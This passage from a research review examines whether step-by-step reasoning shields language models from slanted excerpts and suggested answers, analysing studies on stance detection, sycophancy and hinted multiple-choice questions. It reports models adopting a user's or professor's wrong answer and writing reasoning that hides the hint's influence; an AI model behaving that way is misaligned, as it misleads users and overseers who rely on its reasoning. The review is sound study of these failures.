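The warning can't easily explain why Claude 3 Haiku did better with few-shot reasoning than with zero-shot reasoning, because both prompts contain it. However, the few-shot prompt repeats it with every example, so it appears four times in a prompt about Covid-19. The examples also supply correct labels along with the reasoning, and the labels could account for most of the improvement. Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*, found that written reasoning had minimal impact when models judged sentiment. By altering the examples in the prompt, they also found that the models' answers depended mainly on the information in the examples.

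Beck and colleagues partially tested labelled examples without reasoning. Background written for each tweet, much of it containing opinions, lowered macro F1 by an average of 2.7 points across their four datasets. With ten labelled examples in the prompt, the drop was 2.9 points, so the labels alone gave no protection. But each example came with background about its own tweet, which often describes what the tweet's author thinks, so the examples may have taught the model to trust such background. Nguyen and Kim's examples pair the same excerpt with every label, which should teach the model not to trust the excerpt.

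The effect of examples on the score also varies widely between studies. On Beck and colleagues' SemEval tweets, ten labelled examples raised Qwen2.5-32B's macro F1 from 65.6 to 74.0. In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) selected 187 SemEval tweets whose stance is especially hard to infer, and examples lowered accuracy on them from 58.3% to 47.1%. Nguyen and Kim used one set of examples for each condition, so the drops in their few-shot scores could have been noticeably larger or smaller with other example tweets or another person's reasoning.

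The prompts also differed in how answers were collected. A direct answer counted only if it was a bare label, while the reasoning prompts were followed by a second request for the label. This probably has little effect on the size of the drops in score, since each prompt is compared with itself. It matters more when comparing final scores between prompts, because a model that adds an explanation when told not to is marked wrong only under direct answering.

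### Which way the answers moved

Nguyen and Kim measured net adoption for direct answering and found that answers tended to move towards the stance of the text. They report no adoption rates for the reasoning prompts, so the falls in macro F1 show that the added text hurt performance, but not that the models were still adopting its stance.

A model may instead overcorrect. If the excerpt opposes face masks, a model told not to adopt its stance might become reluctant to answer "against" and label plainly hostile tweets "neither". Its macro F1 would then fall, and its net adoption rate would be negative. That model would need a milder warning, whereas one that still follows the excerpt would need a firmer one.

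Niu and Zhang show that prompts can easily shift the whole distribution of labels in this way. One of their prompts made the model check whether a tweet bears on the target. The model answered "neither" for 142 of the 154 tweets given this prompt, although that was correct for fewer than half of them. Another method staged a debate between cultural camps, and the model labelled 105 of the 187 hard tweets "favour" when only five were. None of the methods they compared on those tweets beat a plain request for the label. Adding Wikipedia text to the prompt lowered accuracy by half a point, or one tweet.

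Averaging over the four kinds of text also hides differences between them. The average combines plain Wikipedia excerpts with slanted rewrites, but a prompt could protect a model against the slant without reducing the distraction of extra text. In direct answering, Claude 3 Haiku's score on the Covid-19 tweets fell by between 9.0 points, with the plain excerpt, and 18.3 points, with the web summary. Separate results for the two rewrites would show whether reasoning narrows the gap between them, which is the part of the loss that slant most clearly causes.

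### Reasoning about subjective labels without added text

*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) had already given reason to doubt that reasoning prompts would help much. It tested them on two tasks in which people often disagree about the right label. One was to identify the emotions in a text, and the other was to identify its moral concerns, such as care, loyalty or authority. A text could have several labels. The models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4o mini, and experts wrote the reasoning for the worked examples.

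On the moral task, examples with reasoning did no better than examples with labels alone. On the emotion task, they greatly improved the smallest model but barely improved the best models.

To find out why, Chochlakis and colleagues scrambled the examples, so that a text might be paired with one text's reasoning and another's labels. This should considerably change the answers of a model that learns from its examples, and it did for the smaller models. But the larger models' answers with proper examples were closer to their answers with scrambled examples than to the correct labels. The researchers call this a "reasoning prior", a way of reasoning about the task that the model acquired in training and that the prompt hardly changes.

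The researchers still judged 95% of GPT-4o mini's reasoning about emotions to be reasonable when the prompt had proper examples, and 89% when the examples were scrambled. They also noticed that models routinely missed sarcasm and then reasoned coherently from the mistaken reading, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence that the label is right.

The scrambling test can show that a model ignores its examples only if the model has room to improve, because a model that already handles a task as well as it can will give similar answers whatever the examples say. These models had room to improve, since they scored below older systems trained for the tasks. The samples were small, with 100 texts per task and three runs.

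One possible reason is that combining several annotators' judgements produces labels that fit no single person's view, and that models treat the resulting examples as noise. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024), a follow-up, suggests this explanation and reports correlational evidence for it, but concludes that other factors matter more.

Nguyen and Kim's results only partly fit this account. If Claude 3 Haiku had ignored its worked examples, its loss should have been about the same without them, but it was at least 7.2 points smaller with them. Perhaps the examples helped because they showed how to treat the excerpt, which is easier to pick up than a new way of reading emotions. The repeated warnings may also have helped. Chochlakis and colleagues added no opinionated background to their prompts, so their work helps explain why reasoning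 may not improve subjective labels but is less useful for judging whether it protects them.

Most later studies also find that the gains are small or absent. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tested models on predicting the emotion words that people used about themselves. Telling the models to think step by step lowered the performance of the larger ones and sometimes led smaller ones, such as Gemma-2-9B, to answer with something other than an emotion word.

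The closest thing to a replication with recent models is *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, a Netflix paper by Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026). They had models make yes-or-no judgements about the sensitivity of users' queries and the quality of generated responses. They compared direct answers with answers that followed written reasoning, averaging over five runs.

| Macro F1, direct answer → written reasoning | Unnamed frontier model | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
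|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 90.1 → 88.7 | 74.8 → 80.5 | 70.7 → 72.4 |
| Response sensitivity | 62.2 → 61.9 | 56.1 → 52.0 | 55.5 → 64.6 |
| Response quality, text | 89.2 → 87.6 | 45.8 → 51.2 | 40.2 → 46.5 |
| Response quality, ID | 51.3 → 52.0 | 54.4 → 53.9 | 50.5 → 51.8 |

The pattern resembles the one from 2024. Reasoning helped the weakest model on every task and made little difference to the strongest. The frontier model lost at most 1.6 points here, but its losses grew when the researchers took a majority vote over eight answers. On response sensitivity, it then scored 69.0 without reasoning and 57.4 with it. Voting reduces random error, so reasoning seems to have pushed the model repeatedly towards the same mistakes. Dong and colleagues think that models trained heavily on mathematics apply the wrong style of reasoning to human judgements. That is plausible, but comparing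 a few models can't establish it, because they differ in many other ways.

Reasoning learned in training may do better on the emotion data that Chochlakis and colleagues used. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), turning on a model's thinking mode improved its score on that dataset in 12 of 14 comparisons, while results on simpler sentiment tasks were mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that two reasoning models did only marginally better than the best non-reasoning models on annotation that normally requires an expert.

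Step-by-step prompting raised stance-detection F1 in *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild*, where models first had to identify each text's target, meaning what it was about. It also improved Qwen2.5-7B's target identification, raising the combined score for that step from 61.9 to 66.7. Reasoning may have helped on this task because it had more than one step.

Beck and colleagues' contrary result, that step-by-step prompting did worse than direct answering, deserves less weight than it seems to. Their prompt ended with "let's think step by step", but their software allowed the model to output only a label, so a model without trained reasoning apparently had no room to write any steps. Qwen2.5-32B's macro F1 on the Covid-19 tweets dropped from 61.9 to 13.4, close to the score of about 12 it would have got by answering "against" every time. A drop that large suggests a problem with the format.

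### What survives, and how to separate the causes

Nguyen and Kim's experiment showed that combining a reasoning prompt with a warning did not reliably protect the models they tested. Losses remained in most cases, even though the warning should have made protection easier. It is fairly clear that zero-shot reasoning failed in at least one important case, and that few-shot prompts did better than direct answering in the two cases where direct answering lost most. The cause of that improvement is unknown.

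The experiment doesn't show that reasoning by itself has no effect, or that models which reason still adopt the stance of the text. It also provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because all four models tested date from 2024 and the two open ones have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and Kim stored each parameter of those two in 4 bits to save memory, which may weaken a model's reasoning. They ran every test once, at a setting that makes a model's output nearly the same each time, so repeating a run would add little. But they used only one wording of each prompt, so we don't know how much the results depend on that wording.

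A better experiment would vary the reasoning and the warning separately. Each model would label every tweet with four prompts: neither reasoning nor warning, the warning alone, reasoning alone, and both. It would do this once with the favourable rewrite of the excerpt and once with the hostile one. For each prompt, let

D = share of tweets whose label moves with the slant − share whose label moves against it

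A label moves with the slant if it is more favourable to the target under the favourable rewrite than under the hostile one. If the two rewrites contain the same facts, a model unaffected by the slant should have a D close to zero.

Suppose D is 20% with neither the warning nor reasoning, 12% with the warning alone, 19% with reasoning alone and 11% with both. Someone who compared only the first and last prompts, as Nguyen and Kim in effect did, would attribute the whole 9-point drop to reasoning, although the warning alone accounts for 8 points. If D were instead 20%, 19%, 19% and 11%, each measure alone would lower it by only 1 point, and reasoning would be valuable because it lets the model act on the warning.

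Researchers should also vary the worked examples, giving some prompts no examples, others examples with labels only, and others the same examples with reasoning. Adding an excerpt on an unrelated subject would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from distraction. All prompts should use the same method of extracting the answer, and the results should include the scores without any added text, so that readers can compare final accuracy as well as the change in scores. The researchers would need models whose reasoning can be switched off, so that the direct answers involve no reasoning.

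None of this would be expensive. Nguyen and Kim's whole study, including training 96 small add-ons to the open models, took about 25 hours of GPU time and about $75 in fees for the commercial models.

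## Chain-of-thought prompting when the prompt suggests an answer

A prompt can suggest an answer without giving any reason for it, as when a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) would count a model that switches to B because of this comment as responding to social pressure rather than evidence.

Step-by-step reasoning has often made models much less likely to follow a bare opinion, so it seems to protect them better here than it did with slanted excerpts. But it has made some models follow bare opinions more often, and differences between the two kinds of experiment could explain part of the contrast.

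### The first tests

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one task, several people comment on each other's honesty, and the model has to work out who is telling the truth.

In some prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer. Others included worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A, to see whether the models would choose A again. A separate experiment tested whether social stereotypes affected answers about people.

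With zero-shot reasoning, the user's suggestion lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 36 points. Few-shot reasoning reduced this loss, but much of it remained. In some settings, reasoning itself did harm by leading the models to the suggested answer on questions where their direct answers had not followed it.

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) repeated parts of this with a later version of GPT-3.5. Examples that always had the answer A no longer had enough effect to be worth measuring, but a user's suggestion still did. On 600 questions about logic, academic subjects, common misconceptions and everyday situations, the suggestion lowered accuracy with zero-shot reasoning from 61.7% to 48.0%. They did not report how much it lowered the accuracy of direct answers, so their result doesn't show whether reasoning made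 the loss smaller or larger.

### Six models, with and without reasoning

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on about 6,000 questions. Roughly half are objective, meaning they have a correct answer. They include academic exam questions, mathematics problems, algebra word problems and questions from a test of common misconceptions. The subjective half consists of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, 696 requests to assess an argument and 1,020 questions from a Thai survey of social attitudes. One dilemma is whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project.

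Each model answered three versions of every question, one with no opinion in the prompt, one with a user's opinion and one with an authority's opinion. The user's opinion read "I think the answer is (B), but I'm curious what you think", with the letter changed to fit. The authority was a Stanford professor who "suggests" that an option is "possibly true". Each version had two prompts, one telling the model to give only its answer and one telling it to think step by step first.

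The opinion had the same wording in both prompts, and neither prompt included a warning about it. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of reasoning better than Nguyen and Kim's, where only the reasoning prompts included a warning against adopting the text's stance.

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Because o3-mini is trained to reason, comparing its "direct" and reasoned answers is a weak test of the effect of reasoning.

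Let A be the model's answer without an opinion, S the option that the opinion suggests, and B the model's answer once the opinion is in the prompt. The researchers always chose an S that differed from A and, on objective questions, from the correct answer. Then

sycophancy rate = P(B = S)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and a professor then suggests a wrong option for each. If 20 of the answers change to the professor's option and 5 change to some other option, the sycophancy rate is 20%. A model that kept all its original answers would score zero.

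### Where reasoning helped and where it did harm

The table gives sycophancy rates on the objective questions, divided by whether the model's answer without an opinion was right or wrong.

| Sycophancy rate (%), direct → with reasoning | User's opinion, first answer right | Professor's opinion, first answer right | User's opinion, first answer wrong | Professor's opinion, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
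| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 | 53.8 → 20.0 | 90.8 → 41.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 | 72.6 → 34.9 | 64.2 → 22.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 | 43.1 → 25.4 | 56.4 → 31.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 | 61.4 → 26.5 | 83.7 → 35.8 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 | 13.4 → 7.0 | 34.8 → 26.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 | 25.2 → 45.3 | 36.6 → 56.9 |

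For five of the six models, the rate is lower with reasoning in every column. The largest drop is for Qwen2.5-7B when a professor contradicts a correct answer, from 83.9% to 20.7%. Even with reasoning, the professor's remark turned about a fifth of the model's correct answers into the suggested wrong one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in every column. Apart from o3-mini, it was the model least affected by opinions when it answered directly, so it had the least to gain from reasoning. That fits the results from Dong and colleagues at Netflix, where written reasoning helped the weakest model and did little for the strongest. But one model is weak evidence for a rule about strong models, and Claude's result may depend on the kind of opinion. In a smaller test with 100 objective questions, Feng and colleagues had the user say "I really like" a wrong option. Claude's accuracy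 fell by 3 points with reasoning (from 89% to 86%) and by 7 points without it (from 83% to 76%).

The professor's opinion had more effect than the user's on every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers attribute this to authority, but only the user's sentence invites disagreement, by asking what the model thinks. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's claim to be a beginner or an advanced student of the subject changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points for any model. Models may give weight to a third party's title but not to a user's description of themselves, or the wording may matter more than the status.

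A lower sycophancy rate doesn't always mean that the model kept its correct answer. When they reasoned, some models often switched to a third option, neither their original answer nor the suggested one. When the prompt included the professor's opinion, Llama-3.1-8B did this on 4.8% of questions when it answered directly and on 36.8% when it reasoned. The researchers regard these switches as independent reasoning, but any third option is wrong if the model's original answer was correct. They don't report how many switches were from correct answers, so the drop in Llama's sycophancy rate from 50.7% to 18.4% may overstate how many correct answers it kept. The problem is smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, whose third-option answers rose by about 12 points while its sycophancy fell by 63.

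This may also explain the paper's finding that reasoning improved accuracy less when the prompt contained an opinion than when it didn't. A model that reasons can reject the suggested answer and still choose another wrong one.

### Four possible outcomes

Feng and colleagues also compared the direct and reasoned answers to each question that carried an opinion, and sorted the questions into four groups:

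- *Persistent*: the model follows the suggestion with and without reasoning.
- *Corrected by reasoning*: it follows the suggestion when it answers directly but not when it reasons.
- *Induced by reasoning*: it follows the suggestion only when it reasons.
- *Never swayed*: it follows the suggestion in neither case.

If chain-of-thought prompting fixes about as many errors as it introduces, the overall error rate barely changes. Someone adding a reasoning instruction to a working system would want to know both numbers, because the system didn't make the introduced errors before.

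| Answers corrected / induced by reasoning | Objective, user | Objective, professor | Subjective, user | Subjective, professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 332 / 26 | 638 / 11 | 624 / 86 | 1,161 / 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 165 / 69 | 232 / 35 | 315 / 278 | 932 / 103 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 147 / 89 | 251 / 63 | 71 / 194 | 530 / 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 170 / 88 | 290 / 29 | 225 / 598 | 922 / 30 |
| o3-mini | 60 / 13 | 135 / 15 | 463 / 63 | 355 / 17 |
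| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 / 159 | 64 / 194 | 7 / 615 | 329 / 370 |

Reasoning corrected more sycophantic answers than it induced in 18 of the 24 cases. Four of the six exceptions involved Claude. The other two were Gemma-2-9B and GPT-3.5 on subjective questions with a user's opinion, where reasoning induced more than twice as many sycophantic answers as it corrected. The paper's claim that reasoning reduces sycophancy "across all settings" is therefore too strong, but its claim elsewhere that this happens "in most cases" is right.

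Some of the induced answers may have little to do with the opinion. The paper's reference baseline is the model's direct answers to prompts without an opinion. If the researchers compared reasoned answers with that baseline too, some answers could have changed merely because the model reasoned, and matched the suggestion by chance. This would matter most on questions with only two options, where every changed answer matches the suggestion. Claude's 615 induced answers on subjective questions could include many such changes. The researchers could settle this by reporting how often reasoning changes an answer when the prompt contains no opinion.

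### Subjective questions and wrong first answers

Models followed opinions much more often on subjective questions than on objective ones. When asked to reason, o3-mini sided with the professor on 8% of the objective questions in the four groups and 71% of the subjective ones.

On a question such as whether to report a colleague, no calculation or fact rules out either option. A model that starts writing reasons for the suggested side will find reasonable ones, and its later reasoning need not contradict them. Following the opinion is also less clearly a mistake than it is on a question with one correct answer.

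The number of options probably exaggerates the gap between subjective and objective questions. The paper's three example subjective questions each have two options, while its objective examples have three to five. If a model's answer to a two-option question is unstable, any change counts as sycophancy, whereas with five options the answer will often change to one the prompt didn't suggest.

Models were also easier to sway when their first answer was wrong. This holds in 23 of the 24 comparisons in the table of rates, all except GPT-3.5 when it reasoned about a professor's opinion. Feng and colleagues suggest that models are less confident on these questions, which is plausible, but they did not measure confidence. An unsure model should give more weight to an outside opinion, especially an expert's. On objective questions, the harm comes from models abandoning correct answers, since switching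 from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy.

The researchers' figures don't clearly support their further claim that reasoning protects correct answers better than wrong ones. In seven of the ten pairs of results that exclude Claude, reasoning lowered the rate by more points when the first answer was wrong. As a proportion of the direct rate, the reduction was larger for wrong answers in five pairs and for correct answers in the other five. Wrong answers also have an extra way to stop counting as sycophantic, because a model that reasons may correct its earlier mistake and give neither its first answer nor the suggested one.

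Reasoning was less reliable when the user named no option but replied to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the small test on objective questions, Claude's accuracy fell after this challenge from 88% to 60% when it reasoned, but only from 81% to 75% when it answered directly. GPT-3.5, by contrast, lost about 11 points when it answered directly and gained one when it reasoned.

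More recent models still follow opinions given without reasons. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models trained to reason. When the prompt said that a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option, the models changed about a third of their answers to that option. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models chose the hinted option 45.5% of the time when the hint was a user's suggestion, more often than with any of the six other kinds of hint.

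### Why reasoning may help less with documents

Feng and colleagues found that when a professor suggested an answer, Qwen2.5-7B switched away from correct answers about three quarters less often if it reasoned. In Nguyen and Kim's experiment, which included the same model, added text still lowered scores in most cases when the models reasoned. The contrast is suggestive, but the studies use different measures. Feng and colleagues count the answers that match the suggestion, while for reasoning prompts Nguyen and Kim report only falls in macro F1.

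Bare opinions also lowered the accuracy of direct answers far more than the excerpts did, so reasoning had more lost accuracy to recover. Wikipedia excerpts lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B's direct answers by at most 3.4 points on any of the three tweet datasets. Neither study tested a model on the same tweet with a bare opinion and with a slanted excerpt, so nobody has properly measured the difference, and the explanations below are only possibilities.

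A model that solves an algebra problem step by step can reach the answer without using the opinion in the prompt, and can then detect any conflict between the two. This is harder in stance detection, where the tweet's wording is the only evidence and no calculation can establish whom "They have rights too" refers to.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) gave three small open models hints towards particular options and had them reason every time. The models kept their original answers most often on algebra problems and switched to the hinted option much more often on commonsense questions. But without answers given without reasoning for comparison, this can't show that reasoning protected the algebra answers. The models may have been surer of them.

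Two results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. On subjective questions with a professor's opinion in the prompt, reasoning corrected 1,161 of Qwen2.5-7B's sycophantic answers and induced only 11, although such questions have no answer to derive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested probability problems, which do have derivable answers, and found that reasoning gave no clear protection against wrong suggestions. But a derivable answer is little help to a model that can't derive it reliably, and these problems were designed to be counterintuitive. The eight models, each tested with and without reasoning, averaged only 59% on them even without a suggestion.

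A cue such as "I think the answer is B" is easy for a model to ignore because it contains no reasoning. If the model writes out its reasoning, it has to generate the reasons for B itself. An argument or an excerpt supplies sentences that the model can reuse.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. When a user suggested the option without arguing for it, the rate rose by 23 percentage points. An argument for the option raised it by 67 points, the largest effect of the nine cues they tried, and the model then answered only 13.5% of questions correctly. They suspect that the model copies faulty steps from the argument, whereas a bare suggestion only draws it towards an option. An irrelevant remark about an option, such as one about where its first letter falls in the alphabet, raised the rate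 by 14 points, so drawing attention to an option might account for more than half of the effect of a bare suggestion.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) suggests the same is true of newer models on questions of opinion. When users asked for the model's view, most models were sycophantic in 26% to 53% of cases. When users argued for a side, sycophancy became the most common result for 11 of 13 models and reached 85% to 94% for six of them.

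However, adding a justification to a wrong answer doesn't always make it more misleading. In the probability experiment, a bare wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11% of its original value. The same answer with a fallacious justification written by the researchers lowered it by 7%, and a wrong solution taken from another model lowered it by 34%. With only 20 problems, the difference between 11% and 7% may well be due to chance. The other model's solution sometimes suggested a different wrong answer, so the quality of its argument may not fully explain the larger drop.

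These results show that arguments can move models further than bare opinions do. They don't show that reasoning protects less against arguments than against bare opinions, because Chua and colleagues did not report how either cue affected direct answers, and Avena and colleagues found no clear protection in any of their three conditions. Encyclopedia excerpts also differ from the arguments in these experiments. An excerpt about face masks gives a model sentences to reuse, but it doesn't name a label for the tweet. It may therefore be less forceful than an argument for option B, but also harder for the model to recognize as a suggestion it could reject.

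Nguyen and Kim's instruction to "integrate" the added text may have led models to rely on it more. Feng and colleagues' prompts gave models no comparable reason to use the suggested answer.

Neither study tested the effect of this instruction by varying it. Text can do harm without such an instruction, since Chua and colleagues wrote in their prompts that the user did not know whether the argument was correct, and the argument still had the largest effect. But the instruction could add to the harm. To find out, researchers could present the same excerpt in one prompt as something to integrate and in another as something the user happened to read, and collect direct and reasoned answers to both. If reasoning reduced the drift only with the second wording, the instruction would be undoing some of the benefit of reasoning, and the prompt's writer could fix that by changing a sentence.

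## How an opinion enters the written reasoning

An opinion in the prompt can change the reasoning a model writes, or it can change the answer the model gives after that reasoning. Someone checking the reasoning for bias may notice a slanted argument, but an opinion that affects only the final answer leaves the argument unchanged.

### Two routes to the answer

Let r be a piece of reasoning that the model might write. The chance of a given answer is a sum over every such r:

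P(answer | question, context) = Σ_r P(r | question, context) × P(answer | question, context, r)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes r, and the second is the chance that it then gives the answer. The context, such as a Wikipedia excerpt, appears in both factors because it is still in the prompt when the model chooses a label after reasoning. We call the context's effect on the first factor the *reasoning route* and its effect on the second the *answer route*.

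In an invented example, a model labels a tweet about face masks many times. Without an excerpt, 30% of its reasoning argues that the tweet is against masks. After such reasoning it answers "against" 90% of the time, and after any other reasoning 10% of the time. The chance of "against" is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

Now suppose a slanted excerpt raises the share of reasoning that argues for "against" to 50% and changes nothing else. The chance becomes

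0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

If the excerpt also raises the two answer rates, from 90% to 95% and from 10% to 20%, the chance becomes

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575

| Chance of "against" | No excerpt when the model answers | Excerpt present when the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written without the excerpt | 0.34 | 0.425 |
| Reasoning written with the excerpt | 0.50 | 0.575 |

An ordinary experiment measures only the top left and bottom right cells. Researchers can fill in the other two by pairing the reasoning written under one prompt with the other prompt and then asking for the answer. Here the reasoning route alone adds 16 points and the answer route alone adds 8.5.

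When the model answers directly, the excerpt affects the label in a single step. Written reasoning reduces the drift only if the excerpt's combined effect through both routes is smaller than its effect when the model answers directly, and the formula does not guarantee this.

### Beliefs the model already has

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) split chain-of-thought into the same two stages. They studied opinions a model has from its training, not opinions in the prompt. They measured a model's belief by the probabilities of its direct answers, and counted the belief as strong when most of the probability fell on one option. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions, and analysed Mistral-7B on commonsense questions in most detail.

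When Mistral-7B had a strong belief, it wrote shorter reasoning that was more likely to support the answer it would have given without reasoning. It focused on explaining that answer and gave fewer reasons to reject the alternatives. Belief also seemed to matter when the model chose its final answer. If the model was already confident, that answer was less closely related to how relevant and explicit the reasoning was.

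These correlations have other possible explanations. A model may be confident mainly on easy questions, where short reasoning that goes straight to the answer is appropriate. Wan and colleagues also calculated many of the correlations from averages over groups of questions. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual questions, so it usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is across individual questions.

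The researchers got closer to a causal test by giving one model's reasoning to another. They chose questions where the reasoning seemed sufficient to reach an answer, but supported a different answer from the one the second model would have given directly. On commonsense questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning 78% of the time when its own belief was weak and 50% when it was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83% and 51%.

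A model can therefore have a complete argument in its context and still give the answer it already preferred. But the researchers didn't control how strong the beliefs were. A confident model is often right, so some of the reasoning it rejected may have been wrong.

### The lean before and during reasoning

An opinion in the prompt can also give a model a preferred answer before it writes any reasoning. Feng and colleagues, who found that reasoning usually lowered sycophancy rates in their experiments on suggested answers, looked for this early preference inside three of their models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

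A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after the last one it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score called a logit. The researchers compared the scores of two options:

ΔL = logit of the original answer − logit of the suggested answer

The original answer is the one the model gave when the prompt contained no opinion. ΔL is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the original answer's probability to the suggested answer's, so it is positive when the original answer is more likely and negative when the suggested one is. A ΔL of 2 means the original answer is about seven times as likely as the suggested one.

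Earlier layers don't produce scores of their own, so the researchers estimated these scores with the Tuned Lens, which adds a small trained conversion to each layer. The conversion turns the layer's internal numbers into a form that the model's final scoring step can use, and it is trained to make the resulting predictions match the last layer's as closely as possible. This gives an estimate of which answer would score highest at that layer.

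The researchers measured the lean before any reasoning by ending the prompt with "Therefore, the best answer is (" and reading the model's scores for the next letter. By the last layer, Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards the suggested option, whether the suggestion came from the user or a professor. The lean was weaker when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, even though it had not yet written any reasoning. Results from the other two models supported this finding.

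Some of the protection may therefore come from the instruction to reason and not from the reasoning itself. Alternatively, the instruction may just weaken the model's preferences among all the answer letters, because a model told to think step by step is unlikely to give a letter immediately.

The researchers then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and took the same reading after each part. In the persistent cases, where the model was swayed both with and without reasoning, the lean towards the suggestion grew as the reasoning went on. In the cases induced by reasoning, the model first favoured its original answer and gradually moved to the suggested one. The corrected cases moved the other way, and the never-swayed cases stayed steady.

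Feng and colleagues conclude that the tendency to follow an opinion develops during reasoning and isn't fixed at the start. Part of this pattern comes from how they sorted the cases. They counted a case as "corrected" if the direct answer matched the suggestion and the reasoned answer didn't, so its lean was almost bound to start on one side and end on the other. The growing lean in the persistent cases is more informative, because the sorting only required them to start and end on the same side. But the opinion stayed in the prompt throughout, so even these readings can't show whether it affected the answer directly or through the reasoning.

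### What swayed reasoning looks like

The same researchers also examined the written reasoning. Three doctoral students described the flaws in 200 examples where the opinion had swayed the model, GPT-4o condensed their descriptions into categories, and a language model then labelled the remaining examples.

On subjective questions, the most common flaw was one-sided argument. In one example, a novelist feels guilty about enjoying writing torture scenes that are crucial to a horror story, and the user suggests stopping. Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning covered possible harm to readers and a possible psychological problem but included very little in favor of continuing. The answer follows from the reasoning, so this looks like the reasoning route.

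On objective questions, the most common flaw was a sudden switch, in which the reasoning supports another answer or none, but the last line gives the suggested one. An algebra example that the researchers classed as a calculation error is similar. The correct answer was 12 and the user suggested 12.5. Qwen2.5-7B's faulty working led to 2, which was not among the options, and the model then answered 12.5. This looks more like the answer route. A model that fails to solve a problem still has to choose an answer, and it may choose the suggested one because it was suggested.

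When reasoning corrected a swayed answer, it rarely mentioned the opinion. In the most common pattern, the model didn't comment on the suggestion and gave the suggested option no more attention than it did when the prompt contained no opinion. So in most corrected cases, a reader can't tell from the reasoning that the model would have followed the suggestion if it had answered directly. Models openly disagreed with a professor more often than with a user.

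The categories describe the swayed cases, but they don't show that the opinion caused the flaws. The labelling prompt described the choice as biased or wrong and instructed the language model to name the flaw, so the model was unlikely to label an argument as sound. The researchers didn't apply the categories to reasoning from prompts without an opinion, where one-sided arguments may also be common.

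Simple measurements of the text show little sign of an opinion's influence. Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning averaged about 223 tokens with or without an opinion in the prompt, and grammar, vocabulary and emotional tone barely changed in any of the three models. But these averages include the many answers that the opinion did not sway, which could hide a larger difference in the answers it did sway.

Interpreting a tweet is more like answering the subjective questions than doing algebra, so a slanted excerpt seems more likely to make the model read the tweet one-sidedly than to make it suddenly switch its answer at the end of its reasoning.

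### Moving reasoning between prompts

Experiments that move reasoning from one prompt to another give better evidence about cause. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Thought Branches* to isolate the effect that passes through the written reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, multiple-choice questions with hints toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

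They then cut the reasoning after each sentence, put the part before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single decisive sentence. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, it could only influence the answer through the reasoning they had kept.

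The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". They argue that a hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step. The word "Wait", which often marks such a check, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

However, some of the increase comes from selection. Reasoning that ends in a particular wrong answer will tend to lead a model to that answer even without a hint. Comparing it with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answers would show how much of the effect is due to the hint.

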